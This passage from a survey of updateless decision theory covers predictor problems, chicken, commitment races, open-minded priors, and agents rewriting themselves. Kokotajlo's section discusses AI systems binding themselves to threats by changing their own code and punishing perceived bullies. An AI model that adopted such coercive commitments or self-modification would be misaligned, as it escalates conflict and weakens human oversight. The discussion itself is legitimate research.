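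The agent's defender had suggested treating someone who acts mad to gain an advantage differently from someone who was always mad, because the agent's response affects the first person's decision to act mad. If the agent would deliberately crash into such a person, a calculating opponent would foresee this and swerve, avoiding the crash.

The other participant answered that this requires something like logical updatelessness, which UDT doesn't have and nobody knows how to achieve in general. The agent described above lacks it, so once it has proved that the human goes straight, it compares $1 with −$35 and swerves. To deter the human, it would have to stick to a policy that looked best before it found the proof.

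The agent's defender agreed that a human who trusts PA would go straight and win. The human needs that trust because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that the human swerves, and the agent might then go straight too. The human can assume PA is consistent, but the agent can't prove it. The participant concluded that a human is "better at predicting UDT than UDT is at predicting itself". The predictor in Slepnev's formal model of ASP has the same advantage, because one of its axioms is that the agent's proof system is consistent.

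Deterrence would also be a gamble. Let *m* be the probability that the opponent is a real madman, who will go straight whatever the agent's policy is, and suppose that any other opponent foresees the policy and gives way. An agent that always goes straight then expects

9(1 − *m*) − 35*m* = 9 − 44*m*.

*m* must be below about 18% for this to exceed the $1 the agent gets by giving way. The agent therefore needs to estimate roughly how common real madmen are among the opponents it might meet, without letting its knowledge of the particular opponent change its policy.

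Thinking more can also harm an agent when nobody exploits the extra thinking. The participant who raised the human's case pointed out that more thinking might make an agent too hard to predict, so that it misses chances to cooperate with others or exploit them.

### Two updateless agents

If someone did build an agent that could stick to a policy chosen before such calculations, it would have an advantage over any opponent who works out its policy and responds as well as possible. Demski describes such an agent as moving first in logical time, and notes that it could bully these opponents or refuse to be bullied by them.

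Two such agents can't both move first. Each wants to know how the other's behavior depends on its own, so that it can choose the policy that gets the best response. But neither wants to base its choice on what the other has already decided, because it would then be like the agent that answers 9 with 1. Demski's post describes the result as a race to make "the most uninformed decision".

As the agents try to get ahead of each other, their options multiply. Chicken has only two actions, swerving and going straight. A rule for responding to the other driver's action picks one of these for each of the two cases, so there are four possible rules. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to respond to the other driver's choice among those four rules, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 options one level higher. The agent also has to decide sooner, and simply enough that the other agent can foresee the result. Demski therefore sees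 little gain in moving from actions to policies. Two agents who choose policies early face the same coordination problem as two who choose actions late, but with more options and less time.

He compares this to asking people to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without seeing each other's. Agents that follow other decision theories may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can use what they have learned about how others behave. A fully updateless agent chooses its policy without that knowledge.

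A UDT agent doesn't know the other agent's prior either. It can coordinate with itself across different observations because it evaluates all of them from the same prior, but two separate agents have no guarantee of coordinating. Suppose two UDT agents play the number game, and each starts out thinking most opponents will give way to a firm demand. Both commit to writing 9, the total is 18, and they get nothing. Either could have done better if it had known the other's prior, but working out what another agent's prior leads it to do is the kind of calculation a UDT agent is trying not to depend on.

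Demski raises the same difficulty for moral theories that ask people to choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Such theories need everyone to step behind the same veil. People often share many expectations, but they learned them by dealing with the same world for a long time. If they put aside everything they have learned, they have no reason to think that others' starting points match their own.

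Researchers had hoped that UDT agents would recognize each other and cooperate. Some simple models show how this could work. In one, two programs play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if and only if it proves that the other cooperates. By Löb's theorem, both cooperate. Demski thinks the models so far cover only special cases or make unrealistic assumptions. The models also don't settle who should give way in Chicken, where each driver prefers a different outcome.

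One commenter doubted that a complete solution exists, because the best player of a multiplayer game depends on who the other players are. If a game has many equilibria and different players aim for different ones, no strategy is best against all of them. Demski accepted that no strategy works whatever the other player does. But he argued that single-player problems are similar, since no strategy works in every environment, yet decision theory can still specify the best strategy given the agent's uncertainty. He wanted an equally satisfying account of games, in which an agent reasons about other agents as it does about anything else.

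### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger more generally. It arises among agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and it will give in to a credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. In a commitment race, each of these agents gains by committing before the others do, and so before it has thought for long. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver finds out in time.

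Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it knows about the others' commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. Two agents commit at the same time, in this sense, if each commits without knowing what the other has done, even if they decide years apart. Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once.

Using the payoffs from the earlier table, suppose each driver can either throw out the wheel now or wait to see what the other does. A driver who waits will swerve if the other has thrown out the wheel. If both wait, assume both swerve.

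| | Second driver waits | Second driver commits |
|---|---|---|
| First driver waits | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| First driver commits | 9, 1 | −35, −35 |

If a driver thinks that the other will commit with probability *p*, the two options are worth:

- Committing: 9(1 − *p*) − 35*p*
- Waiting: 5(1 − *p*) + *p*

Committing is better if *p* is below 10%. A driver who puts *p* at 5% expects $6.80 from committing and $4.80 from waiting, and so throws out the wheel. If the other driver reasons the same way from the same estimate, they crash and each loses $35. Each driver chose correctly given a belief about the other that was badly wrong.

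This can happen even when neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define a fair demand differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

Suppose the two systems have $100 to divide, and the first can't receive more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the second system twice as much as the first, about $67 to $33, because the second could have received up to $100. If each system insists on the share its own definition gives it, the first demands $50 and the second about $67, for a total of about $117. Each then treats the other as a bully and fights, as it has committed to do.

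Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent might make such a foolish commitment. An agent will weigh the benefits of further thought against the risk that others commit first, and this risk pushes it to commit sooner than would be best for everyone. It may therefore commit before it is as wise as it would later become. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how this would have gone if she could have bound herself to any threat she liked.

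Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could make a commitment binding by changing its own code, which would also make the commitment easier for others to believe. He adds that some AI systems may have little to fear from retaliation, and that people do carry out brutal threats, especially where there is no government. But he isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

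*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes that an agent (here an artificial superintelligence, or ASI) not simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. In the number game, an agent that wrote 5 before simulating the human could not be pressured into writing 1. But a human who expected it to write 1 would still write 9, and both would get nothing. Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument and withdrew the claim that avoiding influence in this way is easy, but still thought the method might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster.

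### Committing to wait

Demski first writes that a UDT agent wants to move first in every game, then corrects this to say that it wants the option of moving first. The agent can choose a policy of thinking longer and deciding later, so having the choice early should never make it worse off. Policy selection and UDT 2 both include this option. An updateless driver could therefore commit to waiting, or to going straight only after establishing that the other driver will swerve.

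This is a good reply to the claim that updateless agents must commit to something drastic at once. If both drivers wait, each gets $5. But a driver who predictably waits gives the other a reason to commit, and then gets only $1. Waiting and committing have the same payoffs as swerving and going straight in the original game, so the drivers still have a conflict, now over which of them will wait.

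The damage is small if the drivers have accurate beliefs about each other. If each commits with 10% probability, neither can gain by doing anything else. They crash 1% of the time, and each expects $4.60, which is 40 cents less than if both always waited. The outcome is far worse if each driver underestimates how likely the other is to commit, because both then throw out the wheel.

So the agent has to use its initial beliefs to judge whether to wait. Demski says these beliefs must at least reflect how unreliable they are, so that the agent doesn't choose a policy too quickly. Logical inductors don't guarantee that their early beliefs will reflect this.

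## How much knowledge to set aside

In ASP, an agent earns $999,000 more by acting as if it had never computed the forecast. Most other calculations are worth acting on, so a general theory has to specify which results the agent should use. Soto argued in 2024 that no general rule can specify this.

### Soto's trade-off

His argument has three premises:

1. *Learning improves choices.* As Good's theorem shows, free information does no harm to an agent when nobody else is reacting to what it will do with it.
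2. *Learning removes the benefit of having committed.* An agent that hasn't computed a digit of π cares about what happens if it is odd and what happens if it is even, so it would agree to pay Omega in one case to gain in the other. If it computes the digit and acts on the result, it cares about only one case, and it refuses to pay.
3. *No general rule says which facts to learn.* Whether a fact will help or harm depends on which problems the agent will meet and how others will respond. Agents have different beliefs about this, and each has to decide before it has investigated.

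A simple case shows how much depends on those beliefs. Suppose an agent needs a single rule for a whole class of calculations, either to act on the results or to ignore them. With probability *p*, the next calculation is the forecast in ASP, and acting on it costs $999,000. Otherwise, acting on the result is worth $10,000. Acting on results is better if

10,000(1 − *p*) > 999,000*p*,

which holds when *p* is below about 1%. The agent has to estimate *p* before it knows which calculation it is facing.

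An agent that could foresee its problems in detail would escape the trade-off. In Soto's example, the trillionth digit of π will be useful only if a quiz show host asks for it, so the agent can plan to compute the digit on stage, answer, and forget it. If Omega's offer is the only danger, the agent can plan to pay Omega and use the digit freely everywhere else. But agents rarely know which situations they will face, or even which facts they might come across.

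### Learning everything and ignoring what hurts

An agent in ASP can't avoid the choice by learning everything and then disregarding whatever does harm, because it would judge what does harm by its current beliefs. Suppose it computes that the box is empty. It then expects that disregarding this result would lead it to one-box and get $0 instead of $1,000, so it doesn't disregard it. If it had computed that the box was full, disregarding the result would also seem to cost $1,000.

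The agent can see that the calculation does harm only by going back to its earlier beliefs, under which one-boxing was worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. But its current beliefs give it no reason to go back. Soto presents this as a dilemma. If the agent's method for choosing what to ignore depends on what it has learned, the agent has already lost the benefit of commitment. Otherwise, the agent has decided in advance what to ignore, and is being updateless.

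Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the trade-off is about which actions should depend on which information. An agent that lets more of its actions depend on what it learns can respond better to some situations, but other agents can exploit it in more situations. In ASP, the agent can safely know the forecast only if the predictor foresees that the agent won't act on it.

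An updateless agent with a good prior also makes proper use of evidence. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, show this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and Omega first lets the agent watch some trial tosses. On heads, Omega asks for $10, and on tails it pays $100 to an agent that would have paid. There are two ways for Omega to work out what the agent would have done:

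- It may consider only what the agent would do after seeing these particular trial tosses. The best policy is then to estimate the bias from them and pay if heads is less than 10/11 likely.
- It may average over all the trial tosses the agent might have seen. The best policy is then to pay whatever the trial tosses show.

A UDT 1.1 agent finds the right policy in both cases. It acts as if it had updated on the trial tosses exactly when Omega's reasoning takes them into account.

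One of Soto's readers proposed that agents should always update on calculations but never on observations. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and they would still cooperate in more ordinary Newcomb-like problems. UDT 1.1 follows this rule, so it loses the million in ASP, and the reader was willing to accept some losses of this kind. An agent that saw such a problem coming could still build another agent to face it.

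Like Drescher, who gave the example of the theorem prover, Soto doubted that calculations can be separated so cleanly from observations. He also doubted that every agent would respect the boundary, because some might start with different beliefs and commit themselves before calculating, in the hope of exploiting agents that calculate first.

### Lizard worlds

Setting knowledge aside means relying on an earlier prior, which may be bad. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives the example of an agent whose prior assigns a 50% probability to living in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy matches an updating agent's. If the reward is large enough, a UDT agent with this prior refuses to pay Omega on Earth. It keeps refusing even after seeing that it is on Earth, because it doesn't use its observations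 to rule out Lizard World.

Under the same prior, if the lizards reward agents that would two-box, the UDT agent two-boxes in ASP on Earth whenever the reward is worth more than $999,000. If Lizard World had a probability of one in a thousand, the reward would have to be worth about $998 million.

A designer can't easily avoid such hypotheses, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn. One standard choice, the Solomonoff prior, gives some probability to every world that a program could generate, including many strange ones.

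Dai replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem. Such an agent might think it likely that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Demski agreed that this is a problem but thought UDT's was worse. The apple-avoider sees no evidence against its god during its lifetime, whereas the UDT agent obeys the lizards even though it can see that it isn't in Lizard World.

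Another reader pointed out that for every world that rewards some behavior, there may be another that punishes it, so the effects cancel out. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem, but he thought exact cancellation unlikely. Even a small imbalance can change the agent's choice if the rewards are large. Suppose the prior assigns a 1% probability to lizards who pay $1 billion for two-boxing and 0.9% to lizards who take $1 billion away for it. On average, two-boxing then gains $1,000,000 from the lizards and loses about $980,000 on Earth, so the agent two-boxes.

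A third reader suggested that an agent with limited computing power should first consider worlds that are probable and easy to reason about, and so might never consider Lizard World. This would protect the agent only from worlds that take a lot of computation to consider, and Lizard World, though strange, takes only a few sentences to describe.

### Wrong about mathematics

Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, extends the worry to mathematical beliefs. Agents that update can start with different priors and still come to agree as evidence accumulates, so a poor prior does limited damage. But an updateless agent keeps judging its policies by the old prior. Wyeth found that updateless decision theorists disagree about how old this prior should be. The strongest view is that it should predate the agent, in case someone reasoned about the agent's code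 before deciding whether to create it.

If the prior also covers mathematics, an agent might follow a stupid strategy forever "because it at one point was wrong about math". Suppose Omega uses a digit of π as its coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100,000. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to agents that would have paid had it been even. An agent that considers both equally likely expects to lose $45,000 by agreeing, so it refuses. But if an early mistake made the agent 99% sure that the digit is odd, it expects to gain $8,900 and agrees. If the digit is actually even, the agent hands over $100,000 each time Omega asks, even after it has found its mistake.

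Wyeth thinks this danger is easy to miss when people discuss policies in the abstract, and writes that he "would not build a robot that way". Demski and colleagues also call the early prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", because a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything.

### Partial updatelessness

An agent might avoid both dangers by updating on some facts and not others. Suppose that an agent with the 50% lizard prior is playing ASP on Earth, and that the lizards' reward for two-boxing is more than $999,000. The agent can update on where it is, on the forecast, on both or on neither. If the predictor foresees what each agent will do, the results are:

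| Facts the agent updates on | What it does | Payoff on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Two-boxes, for the lizards' reward | $1,000 |
| Only that it is on Earth | One-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| Only the forecast | Two-boxes | $1,000 |
| Both | Two-boxes, for the extra $1,000 | $1,000 |

Soto notes that such degrees of updatelessness form a lattice rather than a line. The agent that updates only on its location and the agent that updates only on the forecast can't be ranked by how much they update, because each uses a fact that the other sets aside. The arrangement is a lattice because any two agents have a nearest common neighbor in each direction. One neighbor updates on everything that either agent updates on, and the other updates only on what both do. With ten independent facts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 positions.

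The choice of *f* in policy selection therefore covers only a small part of the possibilities. Policy selection orders facts by when the agent learns them, so changing *f* only moves the agent along a single path through the lattice. If the agent works out the forecast before it works out that it is on Earth, no choice of *f* will make it update on being on Earth without also updating on the forecast.

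### Revising the prior

The LessWrong wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited May 2026) describes a compromise in which an agent changes some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. The idea comes from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), which discusses priors that omit a possibility because the agent has never thought of it.

A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, now that it knows of this possibility, and follows the best policy according to that prior. It still doesn't condition on the events that brought the possibility to mind.

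Macé and colleagues use a game of chicken in which Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy and then moves first. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other goes straight, and −10 if they crash. She plans to go straight whatever happens, expecting the other driver to foresee this and swerve. But the other driver goes straight. She then considers that some drivers may be "crazy" and go straight whatever they predict.

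Let *c* be the probability that Alice now thinks she should have assigned at the start to the other driver being crazy. Always going straight is worth −10*c*, because any driver who wasn't crazy would have swerved. Swerving when the other driver goes straight is worth −1, because every driver who foresees it will go straight. Alice therefore swerves if *c* is above 10%. An agent that updated on what it saw would swerve regardless of *c*, and a closed-minded Alice would crash into every crazy driver she met.

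Others can exploit open-mindedness. If *c* is above 10%, an ordinary driver can go straight on purpose, so that Alice thinks of crazy drivers and swerves. She then gets −1 where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best according to its revised prior. They prefer to follow that policy and accept some exploitation. A defender of this choice argued that it gives others a reason to make the agent aware only of things it would have wanted to know from the start.

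In ASP, an agent that already knew the forecast could go either way discovers no new possibility by computing it, so an open-minded agent has no reason to revise its prior. If the agent has never imagined such a predictor, it can form a new prior that leaves the forecast uncertain when it hears the rules, and conclude that it should one-box. It gets the million if the predictor can follow this reasoning in advance. However, Macé and colleagues leave uncertainty about mathematics aside, so they don't explain what beliefs about the predictor's program the new prior should include.

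### Learning which prior is right

Demski argues for open-mindedness on the grounds that we don't know which prior to use. Suppose we build an updateless AI to act on human beliefs and have narrowed those beliefs down to two candidate priors. The AI could find out which is correct, but if it is updateless about this too, it will act on an even mixture of the two forever. That could be disastrous if one candidate is badly wrong, so we would want the AI to update on which prior is correct. Demski thinks we are in the same position as this AI, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

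He makes this more precise with a principle called Eventual Learning. At time *t*, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it would have after updating on everything up to an earlier time *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) grows without limit. The agent sets recent facts aside but eventually updates on each of them. In ASP, it can one-box if *f*(*t*) still comes before the calculation of the forecast.

Eventual Learning and UDT disagree when Omega returns every week, forever, with the same offer about the same coin toss. A UDT agent that pays once pays every week, because the odds in its prior never change. An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning eventually updates on how the coin landed and stops paying. Some readers were happy to keep paying. Demski conceded that the example persuades mainly those who already agree with him, and he came to prefer the lizard example. He offers Eventual Learning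 mainly to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn, and doesn't insist that rationality requires it.

Another approach treats the agent's hypotheses as parties to a bargain. In Demski's example, an agent has $500 and expects up to five offers from Omega about a single coin toss. If it pays *k* times, it ends up with 500 − 100*k* dollars on heads and 500 + 10,000*k* on tails. Nash bargaining maximizes the product of the two amounts, which is 6,150,000 for *k* = 2 and 6,100,000 for *k* = 3, so the agent pays twice and then refuses.

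*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) develops this into a full proposal. In its example, an AI thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and it will soon find out which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the real world counts, making whatever humans turn out to value is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50, so a UDT agent acts on what it learns.

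The result changes if humans also care about what the AI would have made in the other world, whether they value rainbows or puppies. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if humans value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies, an average of 100. Acting on the evidence is still worth 95, so a UDT agent always makes rainbows, even after it has learned that humans value puppies.

In Geometric UDT, the agent starts from the policy it would follow if it updated, and departs from it only when the change makes the outcome no worse under any hypothesis. Among such departures, it picks the one with the highest product of gains across hypotheses. Always making rainbows would achieve nothing under the hypothesis that humans value puppies, so the agent makes what humans turn out to value.

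A commenter thought that always making rainbows was correct, since by assumption it doesn't matter which world is real, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed if the even odds fully describe what humans care about. If they instead describe uncertainty about what humans really value, he thinks the agent should protect those values, whichever they turn out to be.

If two hypotheses value exactly opposite things, any change that helps one harms the other. The best product of gains is then zero, and the agent has no reason to depart from the updating policy, even if other hypotheses would benefit. Demski expects this to be common when an agent considers a very broad range of hypotheses.

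The same veto can arise in ASP. The agent starts with a policy of two-boxing, which earns $1,000, and would do better by one-boxing under every hypothesis that describes the predictor correctly. But under the lizard hypothesis, the agent receives the lizards' reward by two-boxing and would lose it by one-boxing. Unless the agent can make up for this loss in some other way, the lizard hypothesis blocks the switch to one-boxing.

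### Committing from current knowledge, or not at all

Wyeth suggests a more conventional agent that uses EDT to choose policies. It commits to a policy based on everything it currently knows, and then keeps to it. Because it never returns to an older prior, lizards it has already ruled out do not influence it. Wyeth expects it to succeed on problems like Newcomb's if it foresaw them, and thinks that this is all one can reasonably ask.

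If this agent expects to play ASP and hasn't yet computed the forecast, it can commit to one-boxing while the predictor can still take the commitment into account. If it learns the rules only after computing the forecast, committing no longer seems to gain it anything, so it two-boxes.

The agent may also commit too soon. If it can rewrite its own code from the moment it is created, it may make binding changes when it knows almost nothing, which is the same problem a UDT agent has. But it at least uses the mathematics it knows at the time of each change. Wyeth admits that the result could be a patchwork of modifications that nobody fully understands, though he thinks people could still study how it behaves on the problems that matter.

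The philosopher Daniel Herrmann would have agents update on everything and drop talk of counterfactuals. *Coherent Care*, a later essay by Demski, reports Herrmann's view that the two kinds of theory answer different questions. UDT identifies the best policy, while theories that update identify the best action given what the agent has already learned. On this view, an agent that has computed the forecast in ASP should two-box, even though a one-boxing policy would have earned more.

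Demski argues that the two questions can't be fully separated. An agent is a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't make some of its decisions work against others. He prefers to judge a decision procedure as a designer would, by placing it in a problem and seeing how much it earns on average. By this test, UDT does best on any problem in which the agent's expectations match what happens.

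This argument doesn't settle ASP, because Demski's definition lets a decision problem depend on what the agent's procedure would do in various situations, but not on the procedure's code, which the predictor in ASP has to examine. Demski also acknowledges that UDT has a disadvantage compared with CDT and EDT, because someone has to supply the prior and decide which mathematical truths it should contain.

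These approaches differ most when the agent computes the predictor's forecast before learning the rules of ASP. The payoffs below assume that the predictor correctly predicts the agent's choice.

| Approach | What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded updatelessness | Forms a prior in which the forecast is still open, and one-boxes if that prior favors it | $1,000,000 if it does |
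| EDT with commitments from current knowledge | Sees no gain in committing now, and two-boxes | $1,000 |
| Herrmann's full updating | Treats the contents of the box as known, and two-boxes | $1,000 |

### Would an updateless agent stay updateless?

Supporters of UDT often argue that an agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating, whereas an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged. In August 2024, Demski wrote that the second claim was only a conjecture. He also thought that an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance.

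Demski and colleagues have since published the first proofs, which they call sketches. Their simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1 and assumes that the payoff depends only on the agent's outward behavior. For every policy that includes rewriting the agent's code, there is a policy with the same outward behavior, and therefore the same expected payoff, but no rewriting. So the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy at once and never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

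They also prove a result for UDT 1.0, which makes its decisions one at a time, but the result needs much stronger assumptions. Each modification may change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also expect its future choices to be as valuable as the best ones available. Demski and colleagues compare this to a chess player who knows how good the next move will be before knowing what it is.

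Neither theorem covers ASP, where the payoff also depends on how easily the predictor can follow the agent's reasoning. An agent that would one-box only after a long and obscure calculation therefore has a reason to replace itself with a program that simply one-boxes. Macé and colleagues likewise list being easier to predict as one reason an open-minded agent might become closed-minded.

The theorems also don't cover agents that are uncertain about mathematics. For such an agent, it isn't clear what counts as an observation, since its beliefs change as it thinks even when it sees nothing new. If a policy specifies an action for each complete set of beliefs, a logical inductor has to assign probabilities to statements that describe those sets, and these are far longer than any statements it has assigned probabilities to so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that can handle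 statements this long. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions on the agent's beliefs would lead to a theorem, but they haven't proved one.

A commenter on Demski's 2024 post thought the original conjecture was probably false and cited an example from Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* Alice and Bob each choose an agent to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which each agent can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can choose an agent that always defects or an updateless agent that follows EDT. She thinks Bob is equally likely to choose either kind, and that two updateless agents would almost certainly make the same decision.

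An updateless agent acting for Alice would cooperate. Its cooperation is strong evidence that an updateless agent acting for Bob would cooperate too, so it expects 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 from cooperating and about $0 from defecting. But Alice's choice of agent is no evidence about which agent Bob chooses or what that agent will do. She expects to receive $5 on average whichever agent she chooses, and an updateless one would spend $1 of it, so she chooses the defector.

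Finnveden assumes that neither side can see or predict the other's choice. If both could see which agents were playing, Alice would do much better with the updateless one. In his example, an ordinary EDT agent chooses a successor. The commenter argued that an updateless agent has the same reason not to leave a decision to its later self, because the later decision may be correlated with things that its present choice is not correlated with.

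Demski answered that any theorem of this kind needs assumptions, and one could rule out the example by assuming that a decision has the same correlations as an earlier modification that forces it. The commenter agreed that this would work but found the assumption hard to believe, because a person who programs an AI to take some action probably reasons like other people, while a superintelligent AI that decides on the same action a thousand years later probably reasons more like other superintelligent AIs.

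### Would superintelligent agents agree?

Soto thinks superintelligent agents could avoid conflicts with each other simply by being updateless, as some people expect, only if most of them settled on a similar, high degree of updatelessness and avoided commitment races. He estimates the chance of this at below 50%, and says it certainly doesn't look higher than 80%. Greater intelligence may not help, because the other agents become harder to deal with too, just as a Go player who improves finds it no easier to beat an equally improved copy.

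He is also unsure whether competition would favor updateless agents. An agent that sticks to its prior is betting heavily on it, and may be ruined if the prior is wrong. An agent that updates can always respond to what others do and so avoid the worst conflicts, but it may gradually lose its resources to agents that exploit this.

A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) argues that updatelessness alone is not enough to coordinate agents that have never considered each other. Choosing a policy from an earlier state of knowledge helps versions of a single agent act together because they already share that state. Separate agents must first let their policies depend on a new calculation, so that they can take guidance from a common source, such as a contract that each of them can work out.
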